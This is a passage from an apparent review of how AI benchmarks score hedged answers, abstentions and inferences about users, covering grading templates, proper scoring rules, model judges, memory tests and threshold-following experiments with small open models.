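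The headline score also encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, 2c/(2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Answering a question instead of leaving it unattempted adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer has probability p of being right, an average of 2p to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower than the 50% confidence at which Wei and colleagues warn that guessing always helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on *SimpleQA Verified*, 55.6%, so it would have raised its expected score by guessing whenever it had more than a 28% chance of being right.

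The results table for that test also has a "Hedged" column, which shows 64.5% for Claude Opus 4. This is the share of questions the model did not attempt, so it includes every "I don't know" but no tentative answers such as "Probably Lyon".

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. Later studies found more problems with the grading of replies that express doubt. Google's researchers had the grader mark each reply ten times and examined those whose grades varied most. One problem was soft refusals, such as a reply that a television character had worked in a department for "a very long time" but that the show gives no exact number. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the grader too often chose "not attempted" when it should have chosen "incorrect". On one model's replies, its agreement with human experts about this distinction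 rose from 75% to 98% after the researchers added examples of the mistake to the template.

Small changes in a template's wording can affect how an answer is marked. *Cortex* (2026) has a short template that counts incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted. An answer such as "a city in eastern France" is arguably both incomplete and vague, so it could be marked either way.

### Two ways to recognise an abstention

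Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how much the marking method can change a score. He scored 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, in two ways. The prompt told the model to abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right, and a wrong answer lost three points. First, a language model graded the replies with the SimpleQA template, and those graded "not attempted" counted as abstentions. Second, a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unable to answer". The same replies scored −0.234 with the template and −0.543 with the phrase rule.

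The two methods disagreed about 207 replies. In 143 of them, the template found no answer, but the first sentence contained none of the listed phrases. The template method counts these replies as abstentions, which score zero. The phrase rule counts them as answers, and Moon marked them by what the model had said when told never to abstain, which was right 18% of the time. Their average score is therefore 0.18 − 0.82 × 3 = −2.28, which lowers the phrase-rule score by about 0.33.

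The other 64 replies contained one of the phrases in the first sentence but still gave an answer, like "I'm not sure, but probably Lyon". Counting them as abstentions raises the phrase-rule score by about 0.05. Together, these differences explain 0.273 of the 0.309 gap. The rest of the gap arises because the template score is based on the answer in the reply itself, while the phrase-rule score is based on the answer the model gave when it couldn't abstain.

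Both scores are worse than zero, the score for always abstaining. Other conclusions are less certain because, for one reasoning model, the template detected abstentions in 20% of replies and the phrase rule detected them in 1%.

The template seems the better method. In a blind check of 240 random replies from 12 models, its labels matched the final human-reviewed labels 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the phrase rule. A simpler solution is to tell the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". This cut disagreement between the methods from about 9% of replies to 0.4%, but it also changed the behaviour the test was measuring, raising the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

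A test with invented species names shows a similar problem. In *Knowledge Calibration*, researchers at Helmholtz HZI, a German infection research centre, gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and recorded how much each model claimed to know about them. If only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge count as hallucinations, the rates run from 0% to about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge count as partial hallucinations, the range widens to roughly 0.5–92%.

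"Limited" is a hedge, but it still claims some knowledge of a species that doesn't exist, so a marker could reasonably accept or reject it. The researchers compromise by giving three points for a refusal, two for "limited", one for an intermediate claim and none for an extensive one. A model that says "limited" about everything would average two out of three, and one that refuses everything would get full marks. The test would also have to score replies about real species to detect either pattern.

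### Turning words into probabilities

To reward the right amount of doubt, a marker can convert each hedge to a probability and apply a proper scoring rule. Suppose "Probably Lyon" counts as 70% and a plain "Lyon" as 99%. Suppose also that the model's best answer is 60% likely to be right on half the questions, where the evidence is thin, and 99% likely on the other half. The table gives expected Brier losses for three models.

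| Model | Thin evidence | Strong evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never says "probably" | 0.392 | 0.010 | 0.201 |
| Always says "probably" | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.172 |
| Says "probably" only when evidence is thin | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.130 |

The model that follows the evidence does best, as it should, but this result depends heavily on how the marker treats a plain statement. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorts replies into three levels of certainty and by default puts a plain statement in the same level as "likely" and "generally". If the marker here did the same and counted a plain "Lyon" as 70%, all three models would have the same average loss, 0.172.

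The same study shows that people need precise instructions for this task. When the researchers first coded the replies for verbal uncertainty, their Cohen's kappa was 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, coded the replies again and agreed perfectly. This shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but not that ordinary readers would understand the words the same way.

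Hedges don't always express a probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research on human speech, which finds that people also hedge to be polite ("you might have misunderstood this paragraph") and hedge more when the consequences are serious. A model that learned these habits could write "this may be dangerous" when it is almost certain, and a fixed table for converting hedges to probabilities would record that as doubt.

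A tester could instead convert each word to the model's own success rate when using it. If 42% of a model's "likely" answers are right, "likely" would count as 42%. This is useful for someone who already knows the model well, but it is circular as a test of calibration, because any model would look calibrated, even one whose "certainly" answers were usually wrong.

### Scoring what a reader comes to believe

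A tester can give the whole reply to a reader who doesn't know the correct answer, instead of interpreting single words. The reader states how likely each possible answer is, and the tester scores those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train a model in *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations*, with another model as the reader.

The next table assumes that the documents make Lyon 60% likely, Dijon 35% and all other cities together 5%. The reader's beliefs are invented but plausible. A lower loss is better.

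| Reply | Reader's belief in Lyon, Dijon, elsewhere | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| "60% Lyon, 35% Dijon" | 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.82 |
| "Lyon or Dijon" | 48%, 48%, 4% | 0.86 |
| "Probably Lyon" | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.97 |
| "A city in eastern France" | 35%, 15%, 50% | 1.33 |
| "Lyon" | 95%, 2.5%, 2.5% | 1.51 |
| "Which plant do you mean?" | 10%, 5%, 85% | 2.44 |

"Lyon or Dijon" scores almost as well as the exact probabilities. It scores better than "Probably Lyon" because it includes the main alternative. The vague reply also gets some credit, but less than the replies that name a city and express doubt. These scores seem much closer to how a careful person would judge the replies than the grades from any of the templates.

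A model that always hedges gains little from this method. If it says "probably" when the evidence is strong and its answer is right, the reader gives that answer a probability of 70% instead of 95%, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.36.

The clarifying question scores worst because the tester measures the reader's beliefs too early. If the user can reply and the model can then answer, the tester should score the beliefs at the end of the exchange, perhaps with a small penalty for the extra turn.

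The method's main weakness is that the score depends on the reader. An expert may already know where the plant is and ignore the reply, while a trusting reader may believe whatever it says. Testers who use a language model as the reader have to check that its answer comes from the reply rather than from its training data, and that it interprets hedges sensibly.

### Do model judges dislike hedges?

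Older models used as judges often rejected correct answers because they were hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges only had to compare each answer with a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers with plain wording, but 47.8% with the uncertain phrases. Its rejection rate for GPT-4's wrong answers also rose, from 46.8% to 87.2%, so it was treating doubt itself as a sign of error. The 70-billion-parameter version's acceptance of right answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. The phrases did not sway human judges.

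Newer judges do better. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked three models to choose between a right answer in uncertain language and a wrong one in assertive language. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Some errors may be unrelated to hedging, since the researchers don't report results for the same pairs in neutral wording. When the prompt warned about assertive wording, the two weaker judges improved to about 96%. Invented citations were a bigger problem. Gemma chose the right answer only 51% of the time when the wrong one cited fake studies.

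These tests measure whether a judge ignores hedges. A judge that passed perfectly would give "Lyon" and "Probably Lyon" the same mark, as the SimpleQA template does. This is right for a judge that only has to decide whether the answer matches the gold label. To reward appropriate doubt, the tester has to measure the reply's confidence separately and combine it with the judge's mark using a proper score.

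### Credit for several candidates

A tester could also give partial credit for a list that includes the right answer, such as one point divided by the number of candidates. Under that rule, a list never has a higher expected score than its likeliest candidate alone, because its expected score is the average probability of the candidates. "Lyon or Dijon" would have an expected score of 0.95/2 = 0.475, compared with 0.6 for "Lyon".

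Deducting a fixed amount for each candidate works better. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it names the right city and loses c for every city it names. Its expected score is the sum of p − c over the cities named, where p is each city's probability of being right. A model should therefore name every city whose probability exceeds c and, if there are none, say "I don't know" and score zero. This applies the earlier rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, to each city separately, with c as the threshold t.

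At c = 0.2, when the evidence is thin, "Lyon or Dijon" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, and "Lyon" alone has 0.4. When Lyon is 99% likely and Dijon 1%, the expected scores are 0.6 for "Lyon or Dijon" and 0.79 for "Lyon" alone. If the test has equal numbers of both cases, a model that always names both cities averages 0.575, one that always names only Lyon averages 0.595, and one that adds Dijon only when the evidence is thin averages 0.67.

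The charge has to be low for this to work. Above 0.35, naming Dijon lowers the expected score, and above 0.5 no list beats a single answer or an abstention, because at most one candidate can be more than 50% likely. A test that penalizes errors severely therefore can't also encourage models to list alternatives this way.

### Credit for less specific answers

An answer such as "a city in eastern France" covers many candidates without listing them. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to produce such answers. It treats "I don't know" as the limiting case, an answer so general that it excludes nothing.

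Their method asks a model the same question 100 times and groups replies with the same meaning. It takes the most common answer and adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. For each set, another model writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest. The researchers then use questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be for the claims to reach a chosen accuracy.

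One SimpleQA question is where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong, but the more general "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. By giving less specific answers, Llama 3 8B could exceed the 38.2% accuracy of the much larger GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

That comparison needs care because the two models weren't doing the same task. Under the original template, the general answer about Litman would probably be graded "not attempted". Jiang and colleagues changed the grading instructions to accept any reply that is relevant to the gold label and consistent with it. A model that answered every birthplace question with "somewhere in Europe or Asia" would score very well under that rule.

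They therefore also measured how informative each claim was, using the probability a separate model assigned to it given the question. Less probable claims counted as more informative. Informativeness fell steadily as accuracy rose. When the researchers instead simply told the model to make its answers vaguer until it was confident enough, it quickly produced claims with little content.

This measure shows how much information a vague answer leaves out, but a tester who wants a single score still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against information. Adding the two would give credit to some false claims, because a false claim can be improbable and so count as informative. Logarithmic loss avoids this problem by scoring the probability a reader gives to the correct answer after reading the claim. If "a city in eastern France" leaves a reader with ten equally likely cities, the loss is ln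 10, or about 2.3, when the claim is true. If the correct city isn't among the ten, the loss is much larger. "A city in Europe" is safer but leaves hundreds of cities, so its loss is high even when it is true.

### Accepting more than one reply

Sometimes the qualification is part of the right answer. If the company has two plants and the user hasn't said which one, the test's author can accept both "Lyon, if you mean the older plant" and "Which plant do you mean?", and reject a plain "Lyon". Some tests of personalised assistants also accept several replies. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) gives the grader more discretion. Its instructions are to compare the reply with the reference answer if the question has only one right answer, and otherwise to check the reply against the source text as well.

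A model that always asks for clarification would pass every ambiguous question. The test therefore also needs questions that specify the older plant, for which only "Lyon" is acceptable. If there are equal numbers of each kind, always asking and always answering "Lyon" both score 50%, and only a model that distinguishes the two kinds can score 100%.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Some of these questions concerned rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied everywhere, and Full Fact criticised them for leaving out caveats that an accurate answer requires.

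Full Fact marks factual accuracy separately from transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations. This lets readers see when a chatbot is accurate but overconfident. A chatbot could still look transparent by attaching "rules may vary" to every reply, unless the markers also considered whether the rules do vary. They could use the benchmark answer Full Fact wrote for each question to judge this.

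### When qualified people disagree

All these methods can fail if the gold label is wrong or incomplete. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and found real problems with 2.8% of them. For some questions, reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers. One asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, and it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. A model that gave both years would have been right, but the template would have marked it incorrect for contradicting a label that listed only one.

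In *LLMs in public health part 2*, Harris reports a similar check of a multiple-choice benchmark. Experts reviewed a tenth of the questions and estimated that 5.5% were faulty, mostly because a second option was just as good as the official answer. The right response to such a question is to split the probability equally between the two options. Since a model has to pick one and will be marked wrong on half of these questions, Harris puts the highest achievable score at about 97%.

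Test developers usually delete questions on which people disagree. *KoSimpleQA* dropped 338 of its initial 1,501 questions because annotators gave different answers, and Google removed ambiguous questions from SimpleQA. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the questions for which a hedged answer would be best.

Raters can still disagree after unclear cases are dropped. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), three people checked whether 25 generated statements matched the underlying data. Pairs of raters agreed only 74% of the time on average, even with anything a rater had called unclear excluded. The sample is small, but the task was more mechanical than most questions about people or policy.

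The alternative is to keep everyone's labels. Suppose ten doctors review a case, and seven recommend treatment while three recommend waiting. A model that reports a 70% chance that a doctor would recommend treatment matches their split exactly. If the gold label is the majority view, this model gets a Brier loss of 0.09, while a model that overcommits by reporting 100% gets a better score of zero. If the tester instead averages the loss over all ten doctors' labels, the 70% report has the lowest loss, at 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

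The split among experts is the right probability for a model to report when the question is what experts would recommend, but not for every question. When two answers are both correct, as with Lennon's car, the model should name both without expressing doubt.

The split can also mislead when the experts are judging a single fact. Suppose the ten doctors are deciding whether a patient has a certain disease, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the patient had a 50% chance of having the disease beforehand, a vote of seven to three gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the majority is right. The model should then report 97% confidence in the majority's answer. Scoring against the ten labels would give a better mark to 70%, which is far too cautious. A tester therefore needs to know why the experts disagree before scoring against their votes.

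## How are models tested when the evidence is a record of the user?

Some tests ask a model what a user said, and others ask it to infer something about the user. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) calls the first memory and the second inference. The fact that a user ordered two vegetarian dishes is a memory, while the conclusion that the user is vegetarian is an inference, as is any conclusion about what they would like for dinner or plan to do next week.

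A tester can check a memory against the record, but inferences are harder to mark. The record contains only what the user said or did in one place. People also change, so a statement that was true in March may be false by June. Testers seldom know the right answer for real users, so most of these tests use invented users. The designer, usually with a language model's help, writes a profile called a persona and then writes conversations that reveal parts of it. The hidden parts can serve as gold labels, the answers counted as correct. If the persona is vegetarian but the conversations contain only two vegetarian orders, answering "yes" to whether the user is vegetarian matches the gold label even though the record doesn't establish it.

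### Questions about what the user said

LongMemEval, an early test of chat assistants' memory, includes questions about things the user never mentioned, which the assistant should decline to answer. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, which uses much longer conversations. Its 100 invented conversations range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens, and each comes with 20 questions. Two of the 20 ask for information that the conversation doesn't contain, and two concern statements that contradict each other. A language model scores each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several criteria.

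The four models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored up to 0.83 on abstention but never above 0.053 on contradictions, where they had to notice and reconcile two conflicting statements made far apart.

Some high abstention scores are less impressive because the model saw only part of the conversation. On the longest conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest abstention score (0.75) but scored only 0.075 on recalling facts. It could fit only the most recent part of those conversations, so it had good reason to say "I don't know" about nearly everything. When Llama 4 Maverick received five retrieved exchanges instead of the full text of the shortest conversations, its abstention score rose from 0.20 to 0.80, while its score for recalling facts fell from 0.51 to 0.39. Some of that caution probably came from having less information.

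*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions. The history may contain the answer, it may not mention the subject, or it may contradict a premise of the question. In the third condition, the model should correct the premise. For example (invented here), the question might ask which steak a user orders most often when the user has said they don't eat meat. The table shows the share of correct replies in each condition for four of the 13 systems. Mem0 stores extracted facts, BM25 is a keyword search, and the other two systems read the whole history.

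| System | Answer present, early in the history | Answer present, late in the history | Subject never mentioned | False premise | Abstained on false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 32.4% | 23.1% | 99.3% | 14.6% | 82.5% |
| BM25 | 45.2% | 32.0% | 96.6% | 76.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.3% | 32.6% | 96.0% | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.3% | 27.9% | 89.6% | 88.6% | 8.4% |

Of the 13 systems, Mem0 did best when the subject had never come up and worst on false premises, where it usually abstained. Abstaining is safer than accepting the premise, but it withholds something the user has already told the assistant. The conditions use different facts, so the test can't show whether a system changes its reply when the evidence for a given fact is removed.

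With a memory system, it is also unclear whether to judge the model's doubt against the evidence the system holds or the evidence the model receives. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search found the right session for 279, but the system built on that search still failed 220 of them. When Long and colleagues gave the answering model the relevant memory directly, it got about 81% of those failures right. Finding the right session doesn't guarantee that the useful sentence stands out among the rest, or that it reaches the answering model. If the sentence doesn't reach the model, "I don't know" is an honest reply, and the fault lies in the system around the model. Testers scoring the model's doubt therefore have to record what it received.

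### Claims that go beyond the record

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, a test that marks a model's inferences by whether the user's record supports them. Each of its 150 personas has a profile of 15 attributes and reveals three facts. One persona works as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model sees only these three facts and has to write a dating profile, plan a weekend trip, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday present, describe the user's home or say what stresses the user most.

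A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts every claim about the user from the reply and puts it in one of four categories:

- grounded, if it restates a revealed fact
- reasonable, if it follows from one by a single common-sense step
- stereotype, if it relies on what people in that job or group are supposed to be like
- fabricated, if it has no basis in the facts.

The last two count as over-inference, even when the claim matches the hidden profile. The judge also checked claims against the profile, but the results for these tasks don't show how many unsupported claims were true.

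Across 143,616 claims from 12 models, 35% to 49% of each model's claims were over-inferences. The rate varied more by task than by model. It averaged 27% for birthday presents, which a model can base on a stated hobby, and 58% for descriptions of the user's home, about which the three facts reveal almost nothing.

These rates probably overstate overcommitment. If the user asks for a weekend itinerary and the reply mentions that the user is planning a weekend trip, the judge counts that as fabricated, because the request doesn't count as evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rates an upper bound for some tasks. The categories also don't distinguish hedged claims from unhedged ones. One of the paper's examples of a stereotype is that a software engineer's apartment "probably has a modern, functional design". The user in this task asked what the model thinks the home looks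 like, so a clearly marked guess seems a fair reply.

A model could also get a perfect rate by only restating the three facts. MirageBench wouldn't detect this blanket caution because it doesn't measure whether replies are useful. The rate also hides the effect of reply length. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3 Flash had similar rates, but Gemini made about twice as many unsupported claims per reply, as the table shows. The last column is calculated from the published totals, assuming 900 replies per model.

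| Model | Over-inference according to the judge | Over-inference according to the model itself | Unsupported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.6% | 49.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 4.4 |

In a second step, each model sorted the claims in its own reply into the same four categories. Models with less over-inference by their own labels tended to have more of it according to the judge, which Sun and colleagues call the "self-monitoring inversion". The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no inverse relation. Much of the correlation also depends on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, two weak models that rated nearly all their own claims acceptable. Without them,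 it shrinks to −0.33.

The models' own rates are probably no guide to which model over-infers least. The self-check was more useful within a single model, where it identified replies with above-average over-inference with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the model. Part of that may come from recognising the task, since any model that rated describing a home as involving more guesswork than choosing a present would do fairly well.

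Unsupported claims do more harm if the assistant stores them. In a small pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It inferred "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it even after the user described their first trip to a big city for fun. The models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the pilot overstates how fast profiles grow. It still shows that a model can miss evidence against its own earlier guess.

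### Preferences that change

The benchmark in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* tests how an assistant handles a preference as the evidence for it changes. It has 250 personas, five languages and about 25,000 conversational turns, each labelled with one of three states. A preference is established for a user who wrote "I've been vegetarian since 2011" and uncertain for one who has placed two vegetarian orders. It is revised if the first user later praises a steakhouse, because newer evidence has superseded it.

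The researchers distinguished five strategies and asked people which they preferred in each state. Three people judged each of 500 dialogues. The table shows their choices, with the strategies the benchmark accepts in bold.

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the preference | **90.4%** | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | **27.0%** | **20.0%** |
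| Confirm that it still holds | 2.0% | **28.4%** | **24.6%** |
| Hedge by offering options | 4.0% | **26.6%** | **23.0%** |
| Update to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | **26.2%** |

Accepting several strategies avoids imposing a single gold label on cases where people's choices split almost evenly. It also means that an assistant gets credit for doubt only in states where doubt is appropriate. For example, it gets none for asking a user already known to be vegetarian whether they eat meat.

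Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, either chose from four replies, two of which were acceptable, or wrote their own. The next table shows the share of replies that used an acceptable strategy. The bottom row shows the result for a policy of always asking the user to confirm.

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply, average of eight models | 90% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
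| Writing a reply, average of eight models | 83% | 37% | 48% | 56% |
| Writing a reply, GPT-5.4 | 90% | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| Always asking to confirm | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

When the models wrote their own replies, they mostly acted on the old preference, even when it was uncertain (the main strategy in 59% of replies) or had been revised (52%). They could follow a better strategy, because they did so 95% of the time when the researchers told them which one to use.

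The test's design explains part of the gap between choosing replies and writing them. Random choice would score 50%, and the researchers kept only turns in which the acceptable replies ranked above the flawed ones, which makes choosing easier.

Always asking scores higher than every model except GPT-5.4. If each turn counts equally, it beats GPT-5.4 too, by 77% to about 71%, because only 23% of the turns involve an established preference. An assistant that always asked would be tiresome, so the average is a poor summary and readers need a separate score for each of the three states.

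Scores also depend on how the grader treats replies that mix strategies, such as "Here's a vegetarian place nearby. Are you still avoiding meat?" The main score counts only the dominant strategy. For uncertain preferences, the average is 37% on the main score, 3% if every strategy in the reply must be acceptable, and 48% if at least one must be. Most replies made some use of the old preference, often while also asking a question.

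### Are the labels reliable?

A panel of three language models labelled what users revealed in each turn. In a check of 500 dialogues, the panel agreed fairly well with the majority of three people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for the state of the preference and 0.78 for whether a reply was acceptable. The paper presents these figures as agreement between annotators, but they compare the panel with people and don't measure how well the people agreed with one another.

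The simulated users' reactions only loosely matched the labels. When preferences were uncertain, GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy more often than Opus 4.7 (62% against 45%), but the simulated users accepted fewer of its replies (52% against 66%). Some users may prefer a direct answer.

The labels also depend partly on the hidden profile. A preference counts as "revised" once the persona's plan has changed it, and keeps that label until the user states the new preference. In one published example, a woman who normally books three-star hotels writes that she "might push the boat out a bit" for a reunion but hasn't decided. The benchmark labels her preference "uncertain". In the next session she asks for a reunion checklist, which is no evidence that her preference has changed, but the label becomes "revised" because her profile has moved to four stars.

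The mistake has little effect on the score here, since asking, confirming and hedging are acceptable in both states. It matters more when an established preference changes without any sign from the user, because the model then loses credit for following the record. The design allows for such changes, but the agreement with human readers, who judged the state from the conversation, suggests that they are a minority of cases.

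*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies a similar idea to opinions. Users in the test sometimes change their minds after new evidence, and a good assistant should update its picture of the user then, but not when there is nothing new. The design is sensible, but the results are hardly usable. The score meant to detect unwarranted drift multiplies the model's update by the true change in the user's opinion. If the opinion stays the same, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score whatever it does. Some of the published rankings also contradict the scores beside them.

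### Forecasts about real people

Some conversations have gold labels supplied by the participants. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025) builds on earlier work in which a model reads part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and states the probability of an outcome, such as a deal. Models in that earlier work improved on the Brier score of a constant forecast by at most about 10%. For users with two vegetarian orders, a 10% improvement would lower the Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.22.

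Sicilia and Alikhani set models the harder task of estimating how strongly a participant holds a belief. For example, strangers rated how much they liked each other after a video call. The researchers converted each rating to a probability, based on how it compared with the rest of the data, and asked eight models to predict these probabilities.

The raw predictions were much worse than always guessing the average. In one example, a listener replied mostly with "mm", "yes" and "wow". Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the listener was 90% certain of liking the speaker, but the listener's rating implied 27%. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using 100 examples, the best model's predictions explained about 7% of the variation in ratings in one set of conversations. On the calls between strangers, the models' predictions explained an average of 0.5% of the variation, and people's predictions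 explained 2.7%.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But people did badly too, which suggests that the conversations contained little evidence of what the participants felt. Invented personas can hide this problem, because a designer who writes a conversation to reveal a preference tends to make that preference clearer than real people would.

### Scoring by truth or by support

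A truth-based score compares the reply with the user's profile, real or invented, while a support-based score compares it with what the record justifies. Suppose a designer invents 100 users, each with two vegetarian orders, and makes 95 of them vegetarian because the orders were meant to reveal their diet. Among real users with the same record, 60% are vegetarian. The table shows the average loss for each of three replies.

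| Stated chance of "vegetarian" | Truth: Brier loss, invented users | Truth: Brier loss, real users | Support: squared distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The invented users make "95%" look like the best of the three replies by a wide margin, although it is the worst for real users. An assistant trained on such a test would learn how designers write personas. Scoring by support avoids this, and it doesn't reward a lucky guess about a single user.

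But someone has to decide what the record supports, and a judge using MirageBench's categories would have to call "vegetarian" either a reasonable or an unsupported inference from two orders. If the judge calls it reasonable, a flat "yes" passes even for the 40 users in every hundred who eat meat. If the judge calls it unsupported, "yes" fails even for the 60 who don't, and "probably" may fail too. Categories like these amount to a single threshold, so they can't reward the assistant for saying 60% instead of 70%.

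The two standards also give different results for group statistics. Suppose 80% of the yoga teachers who use the app are vegetarian, and a yoga teacher who has just signed up has no orders yet. A truth-based score rewards the assistant for reporting an 80% chance that the teacher is vegetarian. MirageBench would probably class "vegetarian" as a stereotype, even if the statistic is accurate. The statistic is a good reason to put vegetarian restaurants near the top of a list, but not to record "vegetarian" in the user's profile, where other parts of the system may treat it as something the user said. Support therefore seems the better standard for claims that an assistant states or stores as facts, and truth seems better for probabilities.

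A designer who has to use invented users can make the two standards agree by giving 60 vegetarians and 40 meat-eaters the same pair of orders, but needs data from real users to know what the proportion should be.

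## Do models become cautious in the right places when told the scoring rule or trained on it?

A scoring rule can reward caution, but the model still has to act on it, whether it learns the rule from instructions or through training. It should decline the questions it would probably get wrong and answer the rest. In the *Nature* experiment with open rubrics, leading models scored below zero at the higher penalties, but it is unclear from the scores whether the models had misjudged their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule.

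Moon designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. He argues that a model can follow a stated threshold only if it treats abstention as an available reply, compares the threshold with its probability of being right, and has a usable estimate of that probability. He tested 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taking three training stages from each of four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). He used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

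Moon told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below t, and said that an abstention would earn t points. At t = 0.75, all 12 models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. But when Moon told them never to abstain, they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right, so their low scores could partly reflect limited knowledge.

### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

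Moon added the line mentioned earlier to half of the questions. The line limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and it raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. A tester who saw only that increase might conclude that the models had started to follow the rule.

With the extra line, average abstention fell by only 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make a model abstain more often. The table also includes four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

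| Model | No extra line, t = 0.5 | No extra line, t = 0.9 | Extra line, t = 0.5 | Extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 23% | 24% | 39% | 39% |

Once the 12 models were declining 93% of questions, they had little room to abstain more. The other four had plenty of room, but their abstention rose by at most 3.4 percentage points.

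The wording of the prompt affected abstention more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that invited the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. An assistant would be inconsistent if it declined to say whether a user is vegetarian when it needed to be 50% sure, but said "yes" about the same user when it needed to be 90% sure. No fixed level of confidence can justify both decisions. Without the extra line, the models made reversals like this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40.1%.

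This monotonicity check is useful because it needs neither a gold label nor an estimate of the model's confidence. With the extra line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, depending on the model. But passing the check proves little, because a model that declines nearly every question has few chances to reverse itself.

### When the model already has the probability

A model might fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked the model whether to give that answer or abstain.

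If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 40% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the model's willingness to answer when the stated probability fell between the two thresholds, and subtracted the reduction when it fell outside them. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

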